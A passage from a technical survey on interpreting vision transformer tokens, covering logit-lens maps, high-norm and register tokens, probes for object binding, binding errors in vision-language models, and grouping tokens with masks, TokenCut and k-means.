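If α is positive, patches with more evidence score higher, and the map is aligned. If α is −1 or lower, they score lower, and the map is inverted. If α is very large in either direction, all patches score about the same. The model's predictions are identical in each case, so the training loss is no lower in one than in another.

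The toy model doesn't explain why CLIP in particular ends up inverted. Schaffer and colleagues looked for causes by training several hundred small transformers on artificial images, each with one square "object" set in random noise. How strongly the object stood out from the noise made some regimes more likely than others, but didn't determine which one a model ended up in. In one setup, three training runs that differed only in their random seed produced one aligned model, one inverted model and one unexplainable model.

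An inverted map can still be useful. In CLIP-B/16, the object scores below the background in 98% of images, so its position does affect the scores, and a researcher who knows about the inversion can allow for it. An unexplainable map is worse because, on average, it doesn't separate the object from the background in either direction.

A high value of A can be misleading because A compares two averages and ignores the size of the gap between them. A map can count as aligned even when most of the background also decodes to the object's class. The 32-pixel model that Vilas and colleagues examined comes close to this, since 71.91% of object patches and 56.24% of the others decode to the correct label.

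### Tokens that don't describe their own patch

Some tokens give misleading readings regardless of their position in the image. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reports that most patch tokens in the largest DINOv2 model have a norm (vector length) below 100, while 2.37% have a norm above 150. These high-norm tokens become distinct at around layer 15 of 40 and mostly appear on patches that closely resemble their neighbours, such as plain background.

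Darcet and colleagues trained simple probes to find out what high-norm tokens contain. A probe could recover a normal token's position in the image 41.7% of the time, but a high-norm token's only 22.8% of the time. High-norm tokens were also worse for reconstructing the patch's pixels, but better for classifying the whole image, especially on fine distinctions. From one randomly chosen token, a probe identified the model of a car with 85.2% accuracy if the token was high-norm and 10.8% if it was normal. They concluded that the network discards the content of uninformative patches and reuses their tokens to store information about the whole image. A map of what probes read from each token could therefore label a patch of sky with the name of the car.

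To fix this, they trained models with a few extra register tokens, which the model discards at the end. The high-norm tokens disappeared from DINOv2 and two other kinds of model. Training with registers also affected LOST, a method that finds objects without labels. Its score on one benchmark rose from 35.3 to 55.4 with DINOv2 but fell slightly with OpenCLIP. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the high-norm tokens to a small set of neurons and gets a similar effect by adding registers to a trained model without retraining it.

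Registers may cause a different problem. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) points out that, with registers, the class token can take its information from them instead of from the patches. The patch map might then look cleaner but have less to do with the model's output. Schaffer and colleagues' results on this are mixed, since registers raised A from 75.6% to 96.8% in the largest DINOv2 model but lowered it from 63.5% to 41.1% in the next size down.

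Researchers still disagree about what high-norm tokens hold. Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, used sparse autoencoders to break both kinds of token into features. Register features tended to match objects and other high-level content, while high-norm features matched texture and background. Removing the five most active register features lowered the similarity between the model's original and altered representations by 48.17%, compared with 0.31% for the five most active high-norm features. They suggest that high-norm tokens collect texture rather than information about the whole image.

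There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. First, removing the five least active register features did almost as much damage (47.05%), so the drop is weak evidence of what the features represent. Varma and colleagues found that the model tolerates losing one register but breaks down when it loses a second, which suggests that any large disturbance would cause a similar drop. Second, they used the small version of DINOv2, and Darcet and colleagues had found high-norm tokens only in the three largest of six model sizes. Varma and colleagues selected the 2.37% of tokens with the highest norms, which can be done in any model, so they may have studied ordinary background tokens.

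Fan and colleagues challenge the earlier account with different evidence. In the CLIP encoder of LLaVA-1.5, they averaged each image's high-norm tokens and compared the averages across 1,000 images. The cosine similarity was always above 0.99. They infer that these tokens are nearly the same whatever the image shows, and so can't hold much information about it. Removing them left LLaVA's benchmark scores unchanged.

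That doesn't quite contradict Darcet and colleagues, who worked mainly on DINOv2. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.99 still differ by 14% of their length, and a probe can use a small difference. And if the high-norm tokens hold a summary of the image, LLaVA may get the same information from other tokens. Both accounts support ignoring what these tokens appear to show about their own patch when reading a map.

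Fan and colleagues sort the image tokens that enter the language model into three types. Sink tokens include CLIP's high-norm tokens and another small group that attracts a lot of attention inside the language model. Dead tokens, about 30% of the total, are also much the same in every image, but they attract little attention. The remaining 60% or so are alive, meaning they vary with the image and lie close to word vectors.

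Pruning supports the division, since removing the dead tokens raised LLaVA-1.5's average score from 52.7 to 53.7, while removing the same number of other tokens lowered it to 50.1. The types also decode differently. Dead tokens mostly decode to punctuation and fragments, CLIP's high-norm tokens are closest to "igh", and the other sinks are closest to "jav". If one of these fragments is scattered over every map, the tokens that decode to it are probably sinks.

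Even an alive token may describe more than its patch. Fan and colleagues made images in which one small object or piece of text fitted exactly into one patch. The model recognised six objects and also gave the right colour and number for five of them, so one token can carry several attributes. But when text stood on a background of a different colour, the model often gave the surrounding colour instead.

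### Which tokens reveal which objects

A lens uses directions that the model already has. A probe can find information in any direction, so it can show whether a poor map means that the information is missing or only that the lens is unsuitable. In *Interpreting the structure of multi-object representations in vision encoders*, Khajuria, Dias and colleagues (2024) trained probes on COCO photographs that each contain a primary object, such as a cat or dog, and a secondary one, such as a chair or couch. They balanced the object combinations across the 16,288 images so that a probe couldn't guess "couch" from "cat".

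Researchers trained probes on the class token, on the average of an object's tokens, on one random token from the object, and on one random token from anywhere in the image. In BLIP, a model trained on images and captions, probes on the class token identified the primary object with 91% accuracy, about the same as probes on the average of that object's tokens (92%). For the secondary object, accuracy was only 66% with the class token, compared with 81% with the object's own tokens. The class token seems to carry more information about the objects that matter most to the scene, so it is a poor choice for identifying minor ones.

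The results for CLIP suggest that its inverted maps come from the lens rather than the tokens. Probing a single random token from the secondary object identified the object correctly 76% of the time, and probing the average of all its tokens did so 77% of the time. One patch token is therefore usually enough to choose among a few familiar categories, so category in this setting isn't a multi-token concept in the sense used here. One token may not be enough for finer distinctions or for telling apart two objects of the same category.

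Tokens also reveal objects that they don't belong to. In CLIP's last layer, tokens from the secondary object identified the primary one with 88% accuracy, where guessing would give about 50%. A token on the couch can therefore reveal whether the animal in the picture is a cat or a dog. Khajuria and colleagues measure this mixing as

M₂ = A_sp / A_pp

where A_sp is the accuracy of naming the primary object from the secondary object's tokens, and A_pp is the accuracy of naming it from its own. A value near 1 means that the other object's tokens do just as well. The mixing was strongest in a transformer trained only to classify single objects. A random token from anywhere in its images identified the primary object 84% of the time, nearly as often as a token from the object itself (88%).

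An earlier layer often worked better than the last one. For objects that the photographs' captions didn't mention, probes did best at layer 9 of 12 in the base versions of CLIP and BLIP.

### Checks before trusting a map

The regime depends on the model, so the first step is to measure A for the exact model and layer being studied, using a few hundred images with outlined objects. A is worth computing separately for different groups of classes, given how DINOv2-L/14 treats animals. If A is close to one half, a probe is a better choice than the lens.

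A map for an object that isn't in the picture is a useful control. If the map for "dog" highlights the same patches as the map for "cat" in a photograph that contains only a cat, the "dog" map may be showing the foreground, or animals in general. Vilas and colleagues also ran their tests on a network with random weights, which shows how many correct labels appear by chance.

Researchers should remove high-norm and other image-independent tokens from the map before interpreting it. A histogram of the norms shows whether a model has a separate high-norm group. A fixed percentile, like the top 2% used in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026), marks some tokens as outliers even if the model has no such group. Running a few unrelated photographs through the model helps find the other image-independent tokens, since sink and dead tokens look nearly the same in all of them.

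When background tokens decode to an object's label, researchers can delete the object's patches from the input and decode the remaining tokens again. If the label remains, it probably came from the setting, but if it disappears, attention most likely carried it there from the object.

It also helps to decide in advance what will count as a correct reading, because that choice can change the share of correct readings from 2% to 32%. The lens labels each token by category, so even the best map will show two cats lying side by side as a single region marked "cat".

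## Testing whether two tokens belong to the same object

A label such as "cat" describes one token at a time, so it can't distinguish two cats lying side by side. Researchers therefore check whether a probe can distinguish pairs of tokens on the same cat from pairs on different cats. If it can, the tokens contain information about object binding, meaning which tokens belong to the same object.

In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) trained probes of this kind on several frozen models and named the relation IsSameObject. Some cognitive scientists had argued that vision transformers can't bind objects, for example because they lack the feedback loops that may refine object representations in the brain. Li and colleagues thought training could produce binding anyway, since information about which patches belong together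 would help a model direct its attention.

### The probes

Li and colleagues used ADE20K images of 518 by 518 pixels, each divided into 1,369 patches. In each of 16 passes over the data, they drew 64 random patches per image and trained the probes on the pairs among them, which makes 2,016 pairs per image if each pair counts once. They trained separate probes for each layer. The loss penalised a probe for giving the correct answer ("same" or "different") a low probability.

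The probes differ in how they combine the two tokens' vectors, x and y. In the formulas below, σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and training sets the weights W or w and the constant b. The linear probe adds the two vectors together:

σ(Wx + Wy + b)

The diagonal quadratic probe multiplies each number in x by the number at the same place in y:

σ(Σ wᵢxᵢyᵢ + b)

The full quadratic probe can multiply any number in x by any number in y:

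σ(xᵀWy + b)

To see why multiplication matters, suppose each token holds a single number, +1 on the left cat and −1 on the right cat.

| x | y | Same cat? | x + y | x · y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | yes | +2 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | yes | −2 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | no | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | no | 0 | −1 |

When two tokens come from different cats, their sum lies between the two possible sums for tokens from the same cat. A linear probe multiplies the sum by a weight and adds a constant, so its score can be high at one end of the range but not at both. The probe therefore gets at least one of the four cases wrong at any threshold. A probe on the product solves the task with any positive weight, because the product is +1 when the tokens come from the same cat and −1 when they don't.

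Real tokens hold many numbers, and the one that separates the cats may not have a place of its own. If the model stores it as the sum of two entries, the useful product is

(x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂) = x₁y₁ + x₁y₂ + x₂y₁ + x₂y₂

The diagonal probe lacks the middle two of the full probe's four terms. Li and colleagues expected a quadratic probe to work because attention also multiplies two tokens' vectors through a learned matrix when it compares a query with a key.

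They also trained pointwise probes, which first classify each token separately and then compare the results:

p = softmax(W_c x + b), q = softmax(W_c y + b), score = Σ p(c) q(c)

Here p and q are lists of probabilities, and c runs over the entries. In one version the entries are object classes, so two tokens that each get "cat" with probability 0.9 score at least 0.81, even if they lie on different cats. In the other version the entries stand for individual objects. These have no fixed names, so training matches ten unnamed outputs to the outlined objects in each image.

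### Accuracy across models

The full quadratic probe did best from the middle layers onward. In DINOv2-Large it reached 90.2% accuracy at layer 18 of 24. But most pairs of patches in ADE20K lie on different objects, so a probe that always predicted "different" would be right 72.6% of the time. The last column of the table gives the share of that baseline's errors that the quadratic probe removed.

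| Model | Best accuracy | Gain over 72.6% | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Small | 86.7% | 14.1 points | 51% |
| DINOv2-Base | 87.5% | 14.9 points | 54% |
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2% | 17.6 points | 64% |
| DINOv2-Giant | 88.8% | 16.2 points | 59% |
| Supervised ViT-L | 84.2% | 11.6 points | 42% |
| CLIP ViT-L | 82.9% | 10.3 points | 38% |
| MAE ViT-L | 76.3% | 3.7 points | 14% |

Li and colleagues conclude from the low MAE score that binding depends on the training objective and doesn't come automatically with the architecture. But the comparison isn't quite even, because DINOv2 processed each image whole, while CLIP processed it in crops of 224 pixels to get the same patch grid. Two patches of a large object could therefore fall into different crops, which exchange no information.

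A simpler baseline, a single threshold on the distance between the two tokens' vectors, reached 77.16%. The quadratic probe also beat cosine similarity and the model's own query–key score. However, the printed formulas for these two baselines have a minus sign in front of the similarity, so more similar patches would get lower scores. This may be a typo, but if it isn't, both baselines were much too weak.

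The quadratic probe also beat the class probe, and Li and colleagues infer that the tokens encode individual objects as well as classes. This doesn't follow directly, because the class probe reduces each token to a list of class probabilities and so discards most of its information about position and colour. That information helps predict whether two patches belong together, even in a model that doesn't represent individual objects.

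### Identical cars

A harder test puts copies of the same object in one image. Li and colleagues made a picture with two identical red cars, a red car of another brand and a red boat, then applied the trained probe at each layer of DINOv2-Large. In early layers, high scores linked patches with similar surfaces. In the middle layers they mostly linked patches of the same vehicle, and in later layers they linked patches on all the red cars.

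The same change appeared in a simpler picture with two identical cars and a boat. Before layer 12, pairs with one patch on each car mostly scored near 0, as they should. Their scores then rose, and by the last layer many were close to 1. The model seemed to move from grouping patches by individual object to grouping them by class.

Position probably explains part of this. Two identical patches initially differ only in their position embeddings. Without that difference, they would have the same query, key and value, and attention would give them the same output, so a vision transformer has to use position to distinguish them. When Li and colleagues trained probes to predict each patch's coordinates, the error rose sharply at layer 21, which fits the idea that the model discards position information once that information is no longer useful.

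Li and colleagues also placed four copies of a car in one image, aligned each copy with the patch grid in the same way, and subtracted the tokens of the first car from the matching tokens of the other three. The differences formed three clusters, one per car, along three directions. They interpret the clusters as object identities. But the copies differ only in location, so a code for location would produce the same clusters.

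These tests used a handful of constructed images. In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) ran a larger test on synthetic pictures of two identical blobs, 5 to 12 pixels apart. They trained a quadratic probe to tell whether two patches belonged to the same blob, which was true for half of the pairs. The probe's best accuracy was 98.7% for DINOv2 and 99.0% for MAE.

They then scrambled each blob by rotating its patches or shuffling them within the blob. Accuracy fell to at most 87.2% for DINOv2 and 87.3% for MAE. Scrambling breaks the outline but leaves the patches' content and the blob's overall position intact, so an unbroken outline accounts for about 12 points. The remaining cues, such as proximity, still kept accuracy far above the 50% expected from guessing.

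Tartaglini and Lepori traced part of the effect to particular attention heads, mostly in the first four layers. They slid one patch of a blob's edge out of line and measured how much attention it received from its neighbours. In these heads, attention peaked when the edges lined up, and rotating the patch weakened it. Replacing the outputs of the five most sensitive heads with their averages usually lowered the probe's accuracy more on intact blobs than on scrambled ones. Tartaglini and Lepori call this last result preliminary, partly because some of the randomly chosen comparison heads may also respond to outlines.

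### Whether the model uses the information

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Li and colleagues first looked for a link between the probe's scores and attention. In the picture with two cars, they compared the scores at one layer with the attention weights in the next. The correlations in two middle layers were 0.163 and 0.201, so a linear relation with the scores would account for about 3% and 4% of the variation in attention. Attention has many other uses, so we would expect a weak correlation even if binding guides some of it. But nearby patches may also attend to each other for reasons unrelated to objects, which would produce a similar correlation.

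The ablations are more informative. At layer 18 of DINOv2-Large, Li and colleagues multiplied each token x by the probe's matrix W to get a binding vector, b = xᵀW. They shuffled these vectors among some or all of the patches in an image and retrained simple segmentation heads on the altered tokens. They scored the heads by mean intersection over union (mIoU), the overlap between predicted and annotated regions divided by the total area they cover.

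| Share of binding vectors shuffled | Class segmentation | Instance segmentation | DINO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 44.14% | 35.14% | 0.6182 |
| half | 41.03% | 31.39% | 0.6591 |
| all | 39.20% | 28.19% | 0.6749 |

Instance segmentation, which outlines each object separately, fell 7 points, while segmentation by class fell 5. The loss on DINO's class token rose by 9%. This suggests that the model uses the extracted part of the token, and somewhat more for separating objects than for identifying their class.

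The shuffling experiment doesn't show that binding in particular matters. The probe's matrix responds to anything that helps predict the answer, including class and position, so shuffling moves those around too. Shuffling an equally large but unrelated part of each token would be a useful control, but the reported results don't include one.

In a second experiment they moved each binding vector toward the average for its object:

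b̃ᵢ = (1 − α) · average b over the object + α · bᵢ

With α = 0.5, class segmentation rose to 44.91% and instance segmentation to 36.37%. With α = 0, where every patch of an object gets the same binding vector, instance segmentation reached 37.02% but class segmentation fell to 43.59%. The averages come from the annotators' outlines, which give the segmentation heads part of the answer, so a gain of less than 2 points seems small. Li and colleagues say that they haven't established a causal link between binding and downstream performance.

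### How binding weakens with distance

An average accuracy of 90.2% can hide large differences between pairs. Two random patches of the same object are usually close together, so a probe could score well by linking neighbours. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, retrained the probe on equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs. He then measured how its output for same-object pairs depends on d, their distance in patches. The results fit a curve with two parts:

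P(same | d) = a · exp(−d/λ) + c

The first term shrinks with distance at a rate set by λ. The second term, c, is constant, so the probability never falls below c. For DINOv3 on COCO photographs, λ was about 5.5 patches and c about 0.43. The first term therefore falls to exp(−1), or about 37% of its initial value, after 5.5 patches, and to exp(−15/5.5), or about 7%, after 15 patches. The measured probability fell from 0.69 for the closest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart, which is almost equal to c.

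Object size made little difference once Singal held the distance between tokens fixed. On ADE20K, pairs less than 3 patches apart scored 0.74 in every size group. At 10 to 15 patches apart, pairs scored 0.59 on objects covering 8 to 16 patches and 0.54 on objects covering more than 64. Without this control, the share of same-object pairs that the probe classified correctly fell from 97.5% on objects of 2 to 4 patches to 61.6% on objects of 64 or more, largely because big objects contain more distant pairs.

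The decay appeared with three kinds of probe, and Singal takes this to mean that it comes from the model's representation. One of them is a "linear" probe with the formula

σ(Σ wᵢxᵢyᵢ + b)

This probe is linear in the products of the two vectors, not in the vectors themselves. Apart from a scaling factor, it is the diagonal quadratic probe that Li and colleagues used. Their linear probe, which adds the vectors, did much worse, so Singal doesn't show that a sum can detect whether two tokens belong to the same object.

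Agreement among the three probes is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they were all trained on the same kind of pairs. In photographs, nearby patches are more likely to share an object. If the tokens encode position, any probe trained on such pairs can learn to lower its score as distance grows, even if the model links distant patches well. Singal matched pairs for distance in several of the evaluations but doesn't describe doing so in training. He lists position embeddings and the shapes of objects in the training data among the possible causes, but doesn't claim to know the mechanism.

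The fitted curve has a floor at a probability of 0.43, which, with balanced training pairs, leans slightly toward "different". Singal nonetheless takes this floor as evidence that distant patches of an object remain linked. It could support that reading if distant patches on different objects scored lower, but the curve covers only pairs on the same object.

### Same class, parts and occlusion

Singal links the floor to object class. When two patches lay on different objects, the probe was less accurate if the objects had the same class. Across layers, this gap peaked at 13.5 points in DINOv2 and 12.5 in DINOv3. The gap was 12.6 points after matching pairs for distance and 13.1 after matching for object size. A classifier based only on cosine similarity had smaller gaps of 4.8 points in DINOv2 and 6.0 in DINOv3, so the trained probe confused objects of the same class more than raw similarity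 would predict.

This larger gap shows that the probe uses class information, which works well if most of the different-object pairs in its training data come from different classes. The gap isn't evidence that the tokens encode individual objects. On COCO, the gap was 10.5 points overall and 27.8 points among objects of fewer than 24 patches.

The results by layer don't fit the red-car test well. Li and colleagues saw DINOv2 merge identical cars toward the end of the network, but Singal measured a same-class gap in DINOv2 of 13.5 points about halfway through and only 4.0 points in the last layer. Neither result establishes when a model shifts from representing individual objects to representing classes, because identical cars in a few images are an extreme case and Singal tested only four layers per model.

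Singal also tested parts, using ADE20K objects whose parts are outlined separately. The probe linked a patch on a handle with a patch on the mug about as often as it linked two patches from the whole mug. It was trained on outlines of whole objects, so separating the handle from the mug would have counted as an error. The model may still represent the handle as a part in a way this probe doesn't detect.

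Occluded objects scored about the same as other objects of similar size, with a difference of 0.3 points in DINOv3 and −1.3 in DINOv2. Before matching for size, they scored 8 to 10 points higher, but they also tended to be larger and more central. This group comparison doesn't isolate the hardest pairs, where the two patches lie on opposite sides of the occluding object. Li and colleagues show one such case, in which the probe linked separated regions of the same deer, but we can't tell from a single picture how often this works.

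Singal's paper is a single-author preprint, and its comparison across models used one layer and one probe per model. CLIP showed the same pattern as DINOv3, with λ about 7.6 and c about 0.42. In MAE the probe was close to chance, so there was no decay to measure. The value of λ varies with the probe and the way distances are grouped, so 5.5 patches is a rough guide at best.

### Object identity, or proximity and class

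To separate these explanations, a test has to compare patches on objects of the same class, and the two patches in a pair have to be as far apart when they are on different objects as when they are on the same one. *Objects as Addresses* (Sabri, Bilodeau and colleagues, 2026) did this for eight base-size vision transformers. For example, if an image had two zebras and the test used two patches on one zebra, separated by three patches across and one down, it also used a pair with the same offset and one patch on each zebra.

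The measure was AUC, the probability that a random same-object pair scores above a random different-object pair, so guessing gives 0.5. When offsets were not matched, proximity alone reached 0.79 on same-class pairs in COCO, which shows how much of an apparent binding signal can come from distance.

Sabri and colleagues compared the tokens' vectors directly, without training a probe. They chose the best layer and attention head on 102 images and kept that choice for all later tests. Cosine similarity between the tokens in the residual stream scored only 0.55 to 0.63, depending on the model. The queries, keys and attention weights of the chosen heads scored higher, at 0.62 to 0.81. In DINOv2, for example, residual similarity scored 0.563 and attention 0.795 on the held-out images.

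The low residual scores are consistent with Li and colleagues' findings. A head computes its queries and keys from the residual stream, so the information must already be there, probably as a small part of each token that barely affects plain similarity. A trained probe or an attention head can single out that part.

MAE scored 0.812 in this test, the highest of the eight models, although it had done worst with the IsSameObject probe. Together with the blob results, this makes it unlikely that MAE lacks binding. It more plausibly did poorly on ADE20K because class helps a great deal there, and class may be harder to read from MAE's tokens. If so, the ranking of models in the earlier table partly reflects how easily a probe can read class from each model's tokens.

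Sabri and colleagues then looked at where the chosen heads direct their attention. For each patch i they averaged the positions of all patches j, weighted by attention:

μᵢ = Σ Aᵢⱼ pⱼ

Here Aᵢⱼ is the attention from patch i to patch j, pⱼ is the row and column of patch j, and μᵢ is the attention address of patch i. In DINOv2, patches on the same object tended to have similar addresses even if they looked different. In photographs of several people, the address distinguished whether a head and torso belonged to the same person or to two different people, with an AUC of 0.935, compared with 0.651 for residual similarity.

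Pixel-identical copies of a zebra had different addresses. When one copy moved, its address moved with it, and the other's hardly changed. These results come from layer 10 of 12 in a smaller DINOv2 model. Because that layer is late in the network, they suggest that the merging of the red cars doesn't affect every part of the network.

To test whether queries cause this pattern, Sabri and colleagues edited one patch's query in the chosen DINOv2 head. They replaced the part that favours particular regions of the image with the corresponding part from a patch on another person. The head's attention shifted toward that person, while an equally large edit in unrelated directions left it mostly in place. But later heads that separate individuals still favoured the original person, so the edit did not change which person the network as a whole assigned the patch to.

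On balance, these models represent something about individual objects beyond proximity and class. The best evidence is the matched test, because it can't be solved using either cue. The 90.2% accuracy is much weaker evidence, since the probe could use both. "Identity" may be too strong a word for what the models have. Copies can only be told apart by position, and an attention address is a location, so the models may track an object mainly by its position.

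Pairwise scores can also contradict one another across the 936,396 pairs in a 1,369-patch image. On a long train, each patch may score as "same" with its neighbours while the patches at its two ends score as "different". To get a single set of tokens for the train, a researcher has to resolve these contradictions, for example by clustering the tokens or assigning them to slots.

### Mistakes in scenes with several objects

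VLMs sometimes attach a feature to the wrong object, such as reporting a red square in a picture of a green square and a red circle. Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, tested GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 on tasks from research on human vision. All four always found a green circle among up to 50 red ones. Finding a green L among red Ls and green Ts was harder, because each distractor shares a feature with the target. Accuracy was around 90% with five objects and dropped substantially as the number of objects grew.

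The models showed a related pattern when counting, with accuracy high up to about five objects and then declining quickly. They did best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects looked the same. In a third task, listing the objects in a scene, they made more errors when the scene contained more "feature triplets". An example of a triplet is a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle, which could lead a model to report a yellow X.

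Campbell and colleagues attribute these errors to interference between objects that share features. To support this, they showed models pairs of objects, either together in one image or in separate images. GPT-4v listed all the features correctly in 85% of trials with one image and 100% with separate images. Separate images may also show each object in more detail, which could account for part of the gain. Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 100% either way. The four models date from 2023 and 2024, so these results are weak evidence about the strongest current VLMs.

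These mistakes concern which features belong together, while the IsSameObject probe tests which patches do. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measured the former directly. They made images of 18 coloured shapes, drawn from 64 possible combinations of colour and shape, and trained probes to predict which combinations were present. Binding information is the amount by which the model's representation Z reduces uncertainty about the list of objects O:

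I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z)

H(O) is the uncertainty before anything is known about the image, which is 39.9 bits on their test set. H(O | Z) is the uncertainty that remains once Z is known, and they estimated it from the probes' errors. The best probe recovered 19.4 bits (48.5% of H(O)) from DINOv2-Large's class token and 36.8 bits (92.2%) from all the patch tokens.

A VLM usually receives the patch tokens, so an encoder like this one would pass on nearly all the information needed to match colours with shapes. However, the probe nearly always gave most weight to a patch on the object in question. If one patch holds both the colour and the shape, the probe doesn't have to link tokens, so the result may not hold for large objects. Huang and colleagues also didn't test whether a model uses this information.

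*Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) reports that VLMs link an object's features through spatial indices, which encode where the object is regardless of what it looks like. The paper traces binding errors to failures of this mechanism. The mechanism resembles the attention addresses in vision encoders, since both use location to link features or patches.

*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) found signs of interference in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model. Objects that shared a colour or a shape had partly similar vectors. When the model searched for a target, it attended mainly to distractors that shared a feature with the target.

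They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL and two other open VLMs to write down each object's coordinates one at a time before answering. They report that this eliminated binding errors in their counting and search tasks. In Molmo-7B, which already had such training, attention focused on one object at a time as the model wrote its coordinates. When Haputhanthri and colleagues replaced one object's attention map with another's, Molmo became more likely to write the second object's coordinates. If the second object came later in the sequence, Molmo continued from there and skipped the objects in between.

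## Grouping tokens into objects

Probes on pairs of tokens show that a model holds information about which patches belong together, but to study one train or one cat, a researcher needs a definite set of tokens. The three main ways to get one are to take an outline from outside the model, to cluster the model's tokens by similarity, and to train a small module whose vectors, called slots, compete for the tokens. An outside outline is usually the most accurate, but it doesn't show whether the model treats the tokens inside it as a unit.

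### Masks from outside the model

A mask marks the pixels that belong to one object. Datasets such as COCO include masks drawn by annotators. For other images, a segmentation model can supply the masks, such as the widely used Segment Anything (SAM), which outlines objects without naming them. In *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery*, Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2026) started with a dataset that had only bounding boxes and used SAM's successor, SAM2, to produce a mask from each box.

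A mask has one value per pixel, while the model has one token per patch, so the mask has to be scaled down to the token grid. Khajuria and colleagues did this in their probing experiments and then averaged the tokens inside the mask, a step known as mask-based pooling. To allow for patches on the border, one can weight each token by the share of its patch that lies inside the mask:

z_obj = Σ mᵢzᵢ / Σ mᵢ

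Here zᵢ is the vector of token i and mᵢ is that share, from 0 to 1. For the 140 by 210 pixel object, shifted 7 pixels in both directions, weighting lowers the share of background in the average from 15% to 8%. For a 28 by 42 pixel object with the same shift, weighting lowers the share only from 50% to 38%.

The choice of layer also matters, and a small test may be enough to make it. Khajuria and colleagues searched for the layer where probes could best identify the less prominent of two objects from the average of that object's tokens. They then repeated the search with 20 other categories, using objects that the photographs' captions didn't mention. In eight of nine encoders, the two searches gave the same layer or neighbouring ones.

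Attention mixes information from elsewhere into an object's tokens, so even a perfect mask doesn't isolate the object. In BLIP, the average over the less prominent object's tokens was enough to identify both objects correctly in 65% of images, compared with about 12.5% by guessing. Averaging also discards which information came from which token, so it works better for studying an object's category than how its parts are arranged.

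### Cutting the similarity graph

Researchers can group tokens by their similarity if no mask is available or if they want to know how the model itself divides the image. *Self-Supervised Transformers for Unsupervised Object Discovery using Normalized Cut* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) introduced TokenCut, which needs no training beyond that of the encoder. The paper used a small model trained with DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2.

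TokenCut treats the patches as points in a graph and joins every pair with an edge. To set the weight of an edge, it takes the cosine similarity S between the two patches' keys in the last attention layer:

Eᵢⱼ = 1 if S ≥ 0.2, otherwise 0.00001

The tiny value keeps the graph connected. TokenCut then looks for a division into two sets, A and B, with a low normalised cut:

Ncut(A, B) = C(A, B)/C(A, V) + C(A, B)/C(B, V)

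C(A, B) is the total weight of the edges between A and B, and V is the set of all tokens, so C(A, V) is the total weight of the edges from tokens in A to any token.

To illustrate the formula, suppose an image has four tokens, with 1 and 2 on a dog and 3 and 4 on a sofa. In this example, the edge weights are the similarities themselves, 0.9 within each pair and 0.1 across pairs, excluding each token's similarity with itself. Each token's edge weights then add up to 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.1.

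| Division | Weight cut | Normalised cut |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} and {3, 4} | 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.4/2.2 + 0.4/2.2 ≈ 0.36 |
| {1} and {2, 3, 4} | 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.1 | 1.1/1.1 + 1.1/3.3 ≈ 1.33 |
| {1, 3} and {2, 4} | 2 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.1 = 2.0 | 2.0/2.2 + 2.0/2.2 ≈ 1.82 |

Separating the dog from the sofa gives the lowest normalized cut value. TokenCut's own weights widen the gap by replacing 0.9 with 1 and 0.1 with 0.00001. The correct division then has a value of about 0.00004, while cutting off one token still gives 1.33.

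Minimising the weight of the cut edges alone would give the same answer in this example, but not in larger images. With 100 tokens on the dog and 100 on the sofa, separating the two objects cuts 10,000 edges with a total weight of 1,000, while cutting off one token removes a weight of only 99.1. The normalised cut corrects this by dividing the cut weight by the total weight of each side. It is about 0.20 for the correct division and 1.01 for the single token.

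The number of ways to divide 1,369 patches into two sets has more than 400 digits, so TokenCut can't compare them all. It solves an equation that approximates the best division:

(D − E)y = λDy

E is the table of edge weights, D is a diagonal matrix with each token's total weight, and y holds one number per token. The smallest solution, λ = 0, gives every token the same number, so it doesn't divide them. The eigenvector for the next smallest λ does. For the four tokens, it is y = (1, 1, −1, −1), with λ = 0.4/1.1 ≈ 0.36, which equals the normalized cut value of the best division. In a photograph, the numbers vary from token to token, and TokenCut divides the tokens at the mean of these numbers.

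To choose which side is the object, the method finds the token with the largest absolute value in y and keeps the connected region around it on that side. The rule relies on object tokens usually having fewer strong edges than background tokens, which gives them larger values in y. In a close-up, where the object fills most of the frame, it could select the background.

TokenCut returns one box per image, which counts as correct if its intersection over union (overlap divided by total area) with any annotated object's box is above 0.5. It was correct in 72.1% of images from PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of everyday photographs, and in 58.8% of images from a subset of COCO. The earlier method LOST reached 64.0% and 50.7%. Changing the similarity threshold within the range 0 to 0.3 lowered the COCO result by less than 3 points. These figures don't measure what share of the objects TokenCut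 finds, because one correct box per image is enough. Wang and colleagues report that it misses one of two overlapping objects and can't handle occlusion.

Researchers often use k-means to get several groups. It starts with K centres, assigns each token to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its tokens, and repeats the last two steps. *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* (2022) ran k-means on DINO's last-layer tokens as a baseline and counted each cluster as an object. A second baseline cut every image into rectangular blocks, which shows how high a grouping can score without any information from the image.

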